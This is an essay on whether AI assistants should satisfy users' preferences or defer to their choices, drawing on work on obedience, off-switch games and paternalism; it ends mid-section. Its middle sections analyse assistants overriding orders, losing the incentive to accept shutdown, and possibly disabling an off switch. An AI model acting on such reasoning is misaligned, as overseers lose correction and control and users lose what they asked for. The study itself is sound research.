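# Satisfying Preferences or Respecting Choices: Two Aims for AI Alignment

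## Preferences, choices and two aims for an AI assistant

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems act as people want, or as they would have good reason to want. Much of it concerns assistants, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines as artificial agents that take requests in ordinary language, and that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. Anyone who builds an assistant has to choose an alignment target, which is what the system should serve or obey, such as the user's instructions, preferences or interests. For most errands the choice makes no difference, because people usually prefer to have what they ask for, such as a train ticket.

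*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the choice between the two aims makes a difference. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant can follow her original preference for healthy food, or it can, in the paper's words, "respect the autonomy of 'current Alice'".

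These two answers reflect two aims. Under preference satisfaction, the assistant takes whichever available action leads to the outcome that ranks highest in Alice's preferences. Under deference, it does what Alice now chooses because she chose it, without first checking that the choice is good for her. Let $U(a)$ be a number that represents how well action $a$ satisfies her preferences, and let $c$ be the action she now asks for. An assistant with the first aim picks the $a$ that maximises the expected value of $U(a)$, and one with the second picks $c$. Her request can still matter a good deal under the first aim, because it is evidence about $U$ and refusing it may annoy her. But it matters only by way of $U$, so if the salad has the higher expected $U$, the assistant should not order the burger.

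Satisfying Alice's preferences does not always mean favouring the salad. Carroll and colleagues continue the story with an assistant that is rewarded in training for Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits, so it supports her routine unhealthy eating, and she ends up content and endorses the result. The Alice who first asked for help might be horrified. An instruction to satisfy her preferences therefore needs to specify which preferences count, and from what time.

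### What a preference is, and how it differs from a choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". Ranking a burger above a salad is a preference in this sense, but just wanting a burger is not, because it involves no comparison. The ranking is subjective because it is the person's own evaluation, not a claim that the burger is better. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers it to be, whether or not she feels satisfied or even finds out.

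A choice is the act of taking one of the available options. On the view that preferences are states of mind, preferences and choices can differ in several ways. People have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which prize to win in a lottery. Mistaken beliefs can lead people to choose something they don't prefer, as when Alice wants a low-salt meal but orders a very salty soup because she has misread the menu. Manners can also affect what people choose. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the basket but would take it if there were also an orange left, so it would be hard to tell from her choices alone whether she likes apples.

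Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from behaviour. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. Her revealed preference is for that stock over the other investments on offer. Stated preferences are what people report when asked, as when Alice tells her doctor that she would rather eat vegetables than fried chicken. Later preferences are those a person will actually have in the future. Shakespeare's Benedick gives an example when he remarks that a man may love a meat in his youth that he cannot endure in old age.

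Considered preferences are those a person would have if she were informed and reasoning well. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks what someone would prefer after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. In that state, the worker with the employer's stock might prefer a diversified fund. Considered preferences differ from later ones because she may never reach that state. Anyone can learn her preferences next year by waiting, but they may be worse informed than today's.

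### Why the distinction is needed

Some economists have wanted to define preference in terms of choice, with no reference to mental states, as Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. In the simplest version of this approach, a person counts X as at least as good as Y if and only if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. An economist who strictly follows this definition cannot say that Alice ordered the burger although she preferred the salad, because preferring the burger consists in ordering it. Suppose Alice chose the salad on Monday and the burger on Friday, from the same menu. Together, these choices mean that she counts each as at least as good as the other. The definition therefore makes her indifferent between them, which poorly describes someone who told her assistant to refuse her.

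The economist could give Alice one ranking for Monday and another for Friday. This is better because it shows any conflict between her Monday choice and her Friday choice. But the two rankings still can't represent a conflict between what Alice chooses on Friday and what she prefers on Friday, and the question of whether an assistant may override her is partly about such conflicts.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not fully accept Samuelson's view, but a milder form of it was the norm in welfare economics, the branch that judges whether people are better or worse off. *Debiasing or regularisation?* reports that before behavioural economics took off in the 1980s and 1990s, economists generally assumed that each person's preferences were complete, consistent, independent of irrelevant context and revealed in choice, and used those preferences to measure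 the person's welfare. Amartya Sen had already objected in "Rational Fools" (1977) that a single preference ordering was supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, sum up his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually does. Sen wrote that a person with no use for distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool", in a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces.

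The assumption is harmless as long as people choose what is best by their own standards, but Beshears and colleagues collect evidence that they often don't. At four companies that changed the default in their retirement plans, between 25% and 43% of employees had enrolled six months after joining when they had to opt in, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. The default probably didn't change so many people's views on saving for old age. Surveys also find that workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so the worker who holds only her employer's stock may have chosen it because she misjudged the risk or because she likes risk.

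People also change their minds in predictable ways, and Beshears and colleagues give a worked case that fits Alice with little alteration. Imagine someone who counts anything happening now at full weight and anything happening later at half weight. An effort costs her 4 units and brings a benefit of 6 units one period afterwards. Let the effort be eating the salad when she would enjoy the burger more. If the meal is next week, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, and the salad comes out ahead:

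$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = +1$$

When the meal is tonight, the cost counts in full and the benefit still counts for half:

$$-4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = -1$$

She always plans to eat the salad and then orders the burger. The food is the same and she has learned nothing new in the meantime, so only the timing of her choice differs. Beshears and colleagues conclude that a person like this has two competing sets of revealed preferences, and that choosing between them takes a further assumption about what is good for her, which more data on her eating would not supply.

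Alice may not be a case of this kind. Perhaps her doctor has told her that the health scare was a false alarm, in which case her considered preferences may now favour the burger too. Or perhaps she has thought it over and cares less about a long life than she did. Her request would be worded the same in all three situations, and an assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences has to work out which one applies.

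### Where the two aims sit among alignment targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) sets out six things a designer might align an AI system with, each of which has its own problems. Gabriel mostly considers the case of one person and one agent.

1. Instructions: the agent does what the person tells it to do. The trouble is literalism, as with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.
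2. Expressed intentions: the agent does what the person means. This closes the gap between words and meaning, but a clearly expressed intention can still be misinformed, irrational or harmful.
3. Revealed preferences: the agent does what the person's behaviour shows she prefers. Many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and people prefer things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future steeply. They also get used to deprivation and come to want less.
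4. Informed preferences, which Gabriel also calls ideal: the agent does what the person would want if she were rational and informed. These are the considered preferences described above. The designer now has to correct what people are observed to want, and even then a rational and informed person could, on David Hume's view of reason, still aim at harming herself.
5. Interest or well-being: the agent does what is objectively best for the person. Gabriel counts it in favour of this target that such an AI would not be imprudent or help people to harm themselves. The trouble is that something can be in my interest without my being entitled to do it, as with theft.
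6. Values: the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. Someone then has to say which values, and who gets to pick them.

Deference fits the first two targets, especially the second, since hardly anyone wants an assistant that takes words at their most literal. If Alice's message says "burger" and she plainly means the veggie burger she always has, ordering the veggie burger is still deference. Preference satisfaction covers the third and fourth targets, along with later preferences, which the list doesn't include separately. Revealed preferences belong under preference satisfaction even though they come from choices. An assistant that has watched Alice order two hundred salads and infers that she prefers salad is relying on her past behaviour, which may conflict with what she asks for tonight.

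The interest target is similar to preference satisfaction. The two differ when someone prefers what is bad for her, but under both, her present choice is one consideration among others. Gabriel sees merit in the interest target because it would keep an AI from assisting in self-harm. For Alice, this means the AI would be ready to refuse her requests.

Values can accommodate either aim. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle as one way to combine a person's direction of an AI with fixed limits on it. The principle holds that people should be free to act as they wish unless doing so would harm someone else. Since its limit protects other people, it gives an assistant no reason to refuse Alice her burger.

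### Paternalism

Philosophers have argued for a long time about overriding people for their own good, mostly with governments and doctors in mind. The standard starting point is an analysis by Gerald Dworkin, who sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another by doing or omitting something if three conditions hold, which van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, labels interference, no consent and improvement:

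1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The first party does it without that person's consent.
3. The first party does it only because it believes that this will improve the person's welfare, or in some way promote her interests, values or good.

Van Oosterum illustrates the three conditions with a case close to Alice's. Frida wants to eat delicious but unhealthy fried chicken, and her local government taxes fried food out of concern for residents' health. All three conditions hold, but it isn't obvious that the government has done wrong. Dworkin means the definition to be neutral in this way, so that people can agree that an act is paternalistic and then argue about whether it is justified.

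Alice's assistant is a less clear case. It interferes with her if it blocks her payment or quietly swaps the fries for a salad. If it only declines to place an order that she could place herself in a minute, it is doubtful that it meets the first condition. Dworkin considers this condition the hardest of the three to define, and gives the example of a father who puts a sibling in control of a spendthrift child's share of an inheritance. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear what liberty the father has taken away.

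Consent is also hard to judge, because Alice once agreed to be refused. The case is partly about whether that agreement still counts now that she has withdrawn it, so it helps to consider a simpler version too, in which she never gave the earlier instruction and the assistant only predicts that she will regret the burger. Under the third condition, an assistant that refuses her because its developer fears a lawsuit is not being paternalistic.

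Paternalism can be soft or hard. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines soft paternalism as the doctrine that paternalism can be justified only when the person's choice of the restricted action was not substantially voluntary. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to stop him even then. Van Oosterum notes that some philosophers do not count the soft form as paternalism.

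Dworkin also separates weak from strong paternalism, a distinction that bears more directly on an AI that serves preferences. A weak paternalist interferes only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends. If a motorist really prefers safety to convenience, a weak paternalist may make her wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist will also interfere with ends that seem mistaken or irrational. An assistant that aims to satisfy Alice's preferences takes its ends from her, so any paternalism on its part should be weak. It could still be hard paternalism, however. Suppose Alice is sober, knows exactly what is in the burger, and orders it although she ranks her health higher. A soft paternalist would let the order through because she is sober and informed, but the preference-satisfying assistant would still have a reason to stop it.

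This discussion concerns self-regarding choices, those whose effects fall mainly on the person who makes them. Ordering a burger is self-regarding even though Alice's family will care whether she falls ill. When a choice could hurt other people, as driving drunk to fetch the burger could, there is a reason to intervene apart from the chooser's own good. Both aims then need extra principles for how much weight to give each person's claims.

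Within that limit, anti-paternalism is the view that a person's own good is not, or not usually, a sufficient reason to override her choice. An assistant built to defer to people's choices follows this view. An assistant built to satisfy preferences relies only on a ranking of outcomes, so it counts a choice as bad when another available choice would have led to a better outcome. It is an open question whether the aim of satisfying preferences gives the assistant any reason to leave a bad choice alone, or whether someone has to add one.

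## Why an assistant that infers preferences sometimes disobeys

An assistant that aims to satisfy Alice's preferences treats her request as evidence of what she prefers, so it will disobey her when other evidence outweighs the request. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out when this happens and how much the person gains from it. The paper uses "robot" to mean any autonomous system, including an assistant like Alice's.

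### A person who knows her preferences but makes mistakes

In each round of the model, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions. The robot then picks an action, which may not be the one she ordered. Both receive the same reward, so the robot has no competing aims. Only the person knows her preferences.

Each action has features, as a dish has a price and a saltiness. The person's preferences are a list of weights, $\theta$, that represent how much she cares about each feature. If $\phi(a)$ lists the features of action $a$, her reward function is the weighted sum

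$$R(a) = \theta^{T}\phi(a)$$

The weights stay the same from round to round, though *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change over time.

The person sometimes orders the wrong thing. Her chance of ordering an action rises with its value to her:

$$P(\text{order } a) \propto e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how careless she is. When it is close to zero, she almost always orders the best action, and when it is very large, she orders at random. For a given $\beta$, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Milli and colleagues call such a person noisily rational.

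They then define two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the person ordered. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward that the robot expects to obtain for her, compared with following her order:

$$\Delta = E[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})]$$

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so any robot with a positive advantage must sometimes disobey.

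### Why the best robot disobeys

The optimal robot in this model starts with a probability for each possible set of weights. It updates these probabilities after every order and takes the action with the highest expected reward. According to Theorem 1 in the paper, this robot's autonomy advantage is never negative, and it is zero in every round only if the robot behaves exactly like an obedient one.

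Because the reward is a weighted sum, an action's expected reward depends only on the average of the weights that the robot still considers possible. The robot can therefore choose the action that is best for that average. The ordered action is one of its options, so the action it chooses has at least as high an expected reward. The robot calculates that expected reward from its own beliefs, so this guarantee depends on its starting probabilities and its model of the human's mistakes being correct.

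According to Theorem 3, the optimal robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she is, each order rules out every set of weights under which another action would be better. The action she ordered is best under all the remaining weights, so it is also best on average, and the robot obeys.

The other half of the proof starts from a robot that always obeys and so never does better than her orders. If the robot did not begin by ruling out her true weights, it learns them over many rounds. A robot that knew them would correct every mistake she made, so if it still does no better than her orders, she made no mistakes.

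Perfect rationality is a demanding condition, but the robot will rarely disobey a person who is nearly rational. Milli and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, the robot's rate of obedience approaches the share of orders that are optimal. If a person's orders are optimal 99% of the time, the robot will eventually obey her 99% of the time and correct her the other 1%.

### A worked example with two dishes

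Suppose an assistant fetches lunch for a user who can choose dish A or dish B. The assistant is 90% sure from her past orders that B suits her better. The better dish is worth 1 unit more to her, and $\beta$ is also 1, so she orders the better dish 73% of the time. Today she orders A.

Either A is the better dish and she ordered correctly, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.073, or B is better and she made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.243. The chance that A is better, given that she ordered it, is therefore

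$$\frac{0.073}{0.073 + 0.243} \approx 0.23$$

Her order has raised the probability of A from 10% to 23%, but B is still more likely to suit her. Bringing B gains 1 unit with probability 0.77 and loses 1 unit with probability 0.23, an expected gain of about 0.54, so the assistant disobeys and brings her B.

The assistant would also have brought B if she had ordered B, so her order doesn't affect her lunch. Across many days like this one, the assistant obeys about 68% of the time, whenever she orders B. She gets the better dish 90% of the time, compared with 73% from an obedient assistant, and the autonomy advantage averages 0.17 units a meal.

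With two options like these, the assistant follows an order only if its earlier confidence in the other dish was lower than the user's reliability. Here its confidence was 90% and her reliability was 73%, so it disobeys. If each repetition of the order had its own independent chance of error, a second order for A would raise the probability that A is better to 45% and a third to 69%, so she would have to ask three times. Real mistakes are seldom independent, since someone who has misread the menu will probably misread it again. An assistant that accounts for this would need even more repetitions.

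Whether the assistant obeys also depends on the stakes. If the better dish were worth 3 units more, she would order correctly about 95% of the time. After a single order for A, the probability that A is the better dish would be just over two in three, so the assistant would obey. This assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which isn't always true. If Alice's burger is a mistake, it is a predictable one, and she may keep making it however much her health matters to her. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not really noisily rational.

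### What happens when the robot's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues ran simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and $\beta$ set to 2, drawing the person's weights and the actions' features at random. The simulated robot acted on the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the set of weights that made the orders so far most probable. This estimate takes less computing than the optimal robot's average. The robot earned more reward than an obedient robot, and its advantage climbed towards the maximum possible. Its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders. More careless people gained more in the end because they made more mistakes for the robot to correct, but the gains took longer because their orders were worse evidence.

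When the robot's model lacked some of the features that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have. Its autonomy advantage could even become negative, meaning she would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. At lunch, for example, if dish A is the only one without nuts and the assistant's model has no feature for nuts, her orders for A will look like mistakes. Extra features that she did not care about did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than it would have been with the right model, but it still served her better than a blindly obedient one.

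A model can even prevent the robot from following certain orders. Suppose portion size is the only feature in the model, and portions are small, medium or large. A large portion is best if the user values size, and a small one is best if she dislikes it. No weight makes medium the single best choice, so a robot that always acts on its best guess at her weights will not bring her a medium portion, however often she orders one.

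Because of such failures, Milli and colleagues advise that robots err on the side of obedience for now, but eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders. They suggest giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also favour the maximum likelihood estimate, because a robot that uses it follows a person's first order whenever any other preference-inferring robot would, and misjudging how careless the person is does not change its actions.

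The last suggestion is a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain each order on its own. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot earned more than the ordinary one when features were missing from its model, and did as well when none were.

All of this advice depends on the chance that the robot is wrong. The case for obedience weakens as the robot's model of the person's preferences improves, and if that model were perfect, the robot would have no reason to obey, however firmly the person insisted. A waiter who is sure that a regular customer would enjoy the fish more still brings her the steak because she ordered it, not because he might be wrong about the fish. In the model of Milli and colleagues, the fact that a person gave an order is not in itself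 a reason to follow it.

### Waiting for permission

An assistant can also propose an action and wait for an answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that serves a person's preferences would have an incentive to do so. The robot in the game can act at once, which is worth $U_a$ to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise her utility but is uncertain about $U_a$.

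A rational user allows the robot's plan when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. Waiting for her decision therefore never lowers the robot's expected payoff, and raises it whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) explains this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user. As far as the assistant can tell, the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks first, she says yes with a probability of 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking has an expected value of 18.

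Now let the range be −10 to 90, so the assistant is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The gain from asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

People also make mistakes when they answer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for this case. Suppose that the robot's estimate of $U_a$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

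$$G = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U_a)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is how steeply the person's chance of allowing a plan rises with its value to her, and $C$ is the event that she reverses what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is the loss the robot would expect if she pressed the switch at random. As the robot becomes more certain, $\sigma^2$ shrinks and the benefit disappears. A robot fully certain of her preferences will wait only if she is perfectly rational, which is also the condition for obedience in Theorem 3.

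Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence in some cases. They think it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. But in their formula, an adult and a toddler differ only in how reliable they are and how much the machine still has to learn from them.

### When the uncertainty runs out

Uncertainty is a weak basis for lasting restraint, because an assistant that learns preferences is supposed to reduce it. After arranging a few hundred trips, the assistant may be sure that any hotel it picks is worth at least 30 to its user. It can then learn nothing useful from her answer, and if there is any chance that she will refuse by mistake, asking has a lower expected value than booking. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Even before then, an assistant that expects to know her preferences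 better next month has a reason to avoid being switched off today. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limitation of their game, which is that a robot with other ways to learn might disable the switch, find out what the user prefers and then decide for itself.

One reply is that there is nothing wrong with an assistant that stops asking once it has learned Alice's preferences correctly, because she is then better off by her own standards. The danger comes from an assistant that is confident and wrong, and one that started with reasonable probabilities would not end up that way. This is a fair reply, but it depends on the starting probabilities, and no one has shown how to specify ones that would let a machine reliably learn what people want. It also won't satisfy anyone who thinks Alice should get her burger even if the assistant is right about her preferences, because it implies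 that an assistant that correctly overrides her is working as intended.

Neth shows that the incentive to wait can fail long before the robot has finished learning. Take the assistant that is 90% sure about the hotel, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the user's answer is the opposite of what she prefers. She may be lying or deceiving herself, or the assistant may have misheard her. The expected value of asking and doing as she says is

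$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)(45) - 0.1\varepsilon(5) = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

Booking outright is worth 40. Once more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening, in which the assistant takes the answer into account and then makes its own choice. In the hotel case, listening can't lower the expected value, so the assistant always has some reason to listen to her. But if 2% of answers are misleading, it will book the hotel whichever answer she gives, just as the lunch assistant brings B whatever the user orders. The off-switch game was meant to keep people in control without requiring designers to get the reward function right. Neth argues that designers would instead have to get the starting probabilities right, which is presumably just as hard.

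An assistant may act without asking even a person who makes no mistakes, because it knows something she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files that works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system, but not both. The user knows which version she has and the assistant knows which version the code is for, but they can't share this information. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of -5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of -1. Code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one.

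If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to approve only when she has the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to ask. Surprisingly, giving the person more information can sometimes mean that the assistant should ask less often.

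### Clearer signals and further questions

Researchers call these models assistance games, because the machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are. Some recent work on them aims to make the person's actions more informative. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The person wants both new blocks beside the stack, but the robot thinks she probably wants one beside it and one on top.

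If she puts her block at the side, which fits either shape, the robot puts the last block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side. Either way she gets the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, and reads her moves as if she were building alone, she can't correct it with any move.

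The proposed solution is a robot that assumes the person chooses her moves to inform it. If she had wanted a block on top, she could have made that clear by putting one there, so a block at the side indicates that she wants the other shape. If she is perfectly rational, this signal is conclusive, and the robot follows it however strongly it believed otherwise. But the robot still treats her move as evidence, so if she is somewhat careless, a strong enough prior belief can outweigh it.

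The user who wants dish A might likewise say, "I know I usually have B, but today I want A." People rarely say this by mistake, so suppose such a statement is right 95% of the time. The chance that A is better then rises to 68%, and the assistant brings it. She can get the dish she asked for, but only if her instruction is clear enough to overcome the assistant's doubts.

The assistant could also ask her a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends assistance games to agents that use language and have to decide whether to clarify a request before acting on it. In the two-dish example, a fully reliable answer after her order for A would benefit her by 0.23 units on average, because there is a 23% chance that bringing B is a mistake, which would leave her 1 unit worse off. The assistant should ask if the harm from interrupting her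 is smaller than that benefit. But if her answer would be no more reliable than her order, asking once would not help, because even if she said A again, the probability that B is a mistake would be only 45% and the assistant would still bring B.

### Disobeying only to prevent harm

Other researchers justify disobedience on the grounds that the assistant can recognise dangers the human can't. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog that refuses to step into a road when its handler tells it to. The handler proposes an action, and the dog, which can recognise harmful actions when the handler can't, obeys or disobeys. The dog gains 1 point for blocking a harmful action, and loses 1 point if it blocks a harmless one or if it obeys and the handler comes to harm. Its best policy is to block harmful actions and obey all others, which doesn't require knowing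 where the handler wants to go.

An assistant built this way would bring the user dish A, since neither dish is harmful and it would lose a point for refusing. What it would do about Alice's burger depends on whether the designer counts fast food as harm. The model also has a flaw, which appears in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where no safe action leads to the handler's goal. The dog can then earn points indefinitely by blocking harmful proposals, while the handler never reaches the goal.

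Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, simulate robots that can comply, refuse, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. Their refusals depend on estimates of the risk and of the person's trust and mood. People who read examples of the robots' responses rated refusals that offered a safe alternative as the most trustworthy.

Hornig and Mirsky's dog obeys harmless commands because its designers penalised it for refusing them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a related result for an instruction to shut down. They confirm that, when people reason imperfectly, a robot will stay under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about their preferences. They add that a person who can't rank two options can look more error-prone than she is. If she has to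 choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot that assumes she has a complete ranking will interpret the change as a mistake and trust her orders less.

Benavoli and colleagues then ask what would make a shutdown instruction binding. If the robot adds a finite value for obeying to the value of its task, a valuable enough task will outweigh the instruction. For example, a robot that counts disobedience as a loss of 100 units will keep working if finishing the task is worth 101. They propose a strict order of priority, in which the robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the task's value only among those that do. The robot then obeys however valuable the task is, even when it is certain that carrying on would be better. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly describes deference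 as something that may hold even when an AI system believes it understands people's future preferences better than they do. An assistant that treats orders only as evidence would not defer in that situation, so a designer who wants it to must build in a separate rule.

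## Overriding a present choice for the sake of later preferences

Suppose the assistant has no doubt that Alice wants the burger tonight. She has read the menu correctly, knows what is in the burger, and will enjoy it. An assistant that aims to satisfy her preferences can still have a reason to refuse her, because that aim includes the preferences she will have later.

### Adding up satisfaction over time

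Say that the burger is worth 4 units more to Alice tonight than the salad, and that she will regret it by 1 unit on each of the next ten days. If the assistant adds up her satisfaction over the whole period, the burger scores

$$4 - (10 \times 1) = -6$$

compared with 0 for the salad, so the assistant should refuse. In the lunch example, the user could get dish A by repeating her order, since each repetition was further evidence that she meant it. Here the assistant already believes Alice. She could even say that she knows about the regret and wants the burger anyway, and the total would still be −6.

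Other changes would lead the assistant to order the burger. If there is only a 30% chance that she will regret it, the burger scores +1. The assistant also orders it if refusing would make her worse off by more than 6 units, for example because she would resent the refusal by 1 unit a day for a week. In both cases the assistant orders the burger because doing so gives the higher total, and the fact that she chose it adds nothing to that total.

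Two recent papers argue that AI developers give too little weight to how users fare later. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises training assistants on ratings of immediate satisfaction, and calls for aligning them with long-term well-being instead. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) adds that people get used to short-term boosts, so an assistant that keeps providing them may not leave anyone better off for long. This is a fair complaint about an assistant that flatters its users. But the further ahead an assistant looks, the more later preferences it can count against what its user chooses now.

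### What Alice wants for later and what she will want later

Alice also has preferences tonight about how next week should go, and these may differ from the ones she will have next week. The philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished three kinds of preference. Now-for-now preferences are what a person now wants for the present, now-for-then preferences are what she now wants for a later time, and then-for-then preferences are what she will want at that later time. Hare held that a prudent person maximises the satisfaction of her now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. On this view, what Alice now wants for next week counts only if she will still want it then.

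Suppose Alice thinks tonight that guilt about food is silly, and counts each of the ten days of regret as a loss of only 0.1 units. The burger then scores 4 − 1 = +3 on her preferences tonight about both the meal and the week ahead, but −6 on Hare's sum. Both calculations use the same facts about the burger and the regret, so the verdict depends only on whether the assistant counts Alice's view of next week as it is tonight or as it will be when the week comes.

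Regret is hard to place in this scheme because it is a later preference about an earlier time. If Alice feels guilty at breakfast for ten days, those breakfasts are worse for her, and the ten units belong in Hare's sum. If she would only say, when asked, that the salad would have been better, her days still go as she wants them to, and the burger scores +4. An assistant that predicts Alice will regret the burger therefore needs to know whether she will feel guilty or only judge that the salad would have been better.

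Moreno (2025) discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which someone favours an adventurous life in youth and a quiet one in old age. If she lives adventurously while young and quietly when old, she has the life she favours at each time, but she also disapproves at each time of the other half of her life, and Hare's sum leaves this out. Bricker, in *Prudence* (1980), describes a man who achieves every goal of his youth and then, in old age, looks back on it with disgust. He planned well, judged by what he wanted when he was young, but he now thinks he wasted his youth, and it isn't obvious that either view should settle the matter.

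### For and against temporal neutrality

Counting a unit next Tuesday the same as a unit tonight assumes temporal neutrality. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, defines this as the requirement to be equally concerned about all parts of someone's life and to give the timing of a benefit or harm no weight in itself. A temporally neutral person can still discount distant events because they are less certain. She goes to the dentist for a check-up because an unpleasant hour now prevents a worse one later.

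The usual argument for neutrality appeals to compensation. If Alice gives up the burger, she is compensated because she has the better week herself. If she gives it up so that a stranger can have a better week, she gets nothing back unless the stranger returns the favour. Nagel made a related argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). As Brink explains it, someone who sees no reason to provide for her future fails to recognise that the present is just one time among others.

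Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thinks this position is unstable. A self-interested person holds that it matters a great deal who gets a benefit, but not when they get it. But if she can ask why she should make sacrifices for other people, she can equally ask why she should make sacrifices now for herself in ten years. Brink replies that the two questions differ because a person at a single instant can't carry out a project or be compensated for anything. Longer stretches of a life overlap, with no clear place to divide them, so the whole person is the natural unit.

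Parfit's other objection concerns changes in values. Nagel imagined a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, and who expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Under neutrality, he should weigh his future values equally with his present ones, after allowing for the chance that his prediction is wrong. He should therefore hesitate to sign a petition that might embarrass him in middle age. Parfit argues that this is irrational, because he would be giving equal weight to what he believes is worthwhile and what he believes is worthless. It makes no difference if the young man thinks he is growing wiser, because if he can predict a particular change of mind and believes it will be an improvement, he has in effect already changed his mind.

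This gives Alice a reply to the assistant in some cases. If she has thought it over and decided that a long life matters less than she used to believe, her regret next week would rest on a judgement she now rejects, and she can reasonably discount it. If she is simply hungry, she has no such reply. Even in the first case, Parfit's argument is about what Alice can coherently do. Her assistant, unlike Alice, can treat her present convictions as one opinion among several. The argument would apply to the assistant only if the assistant also had to see things from her present point of view, and a rule requiring that is already close to deference.

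Parfit does not think that present desires deserve extra weight when we judge what is best for someone. Parfit writes that if overriding them is wrong, it is because doing so infringes the person's autonomy. On this view, someone can object to the assistant's refusal and still accept that the burger scores −6.

### Desires that Alice has dropped

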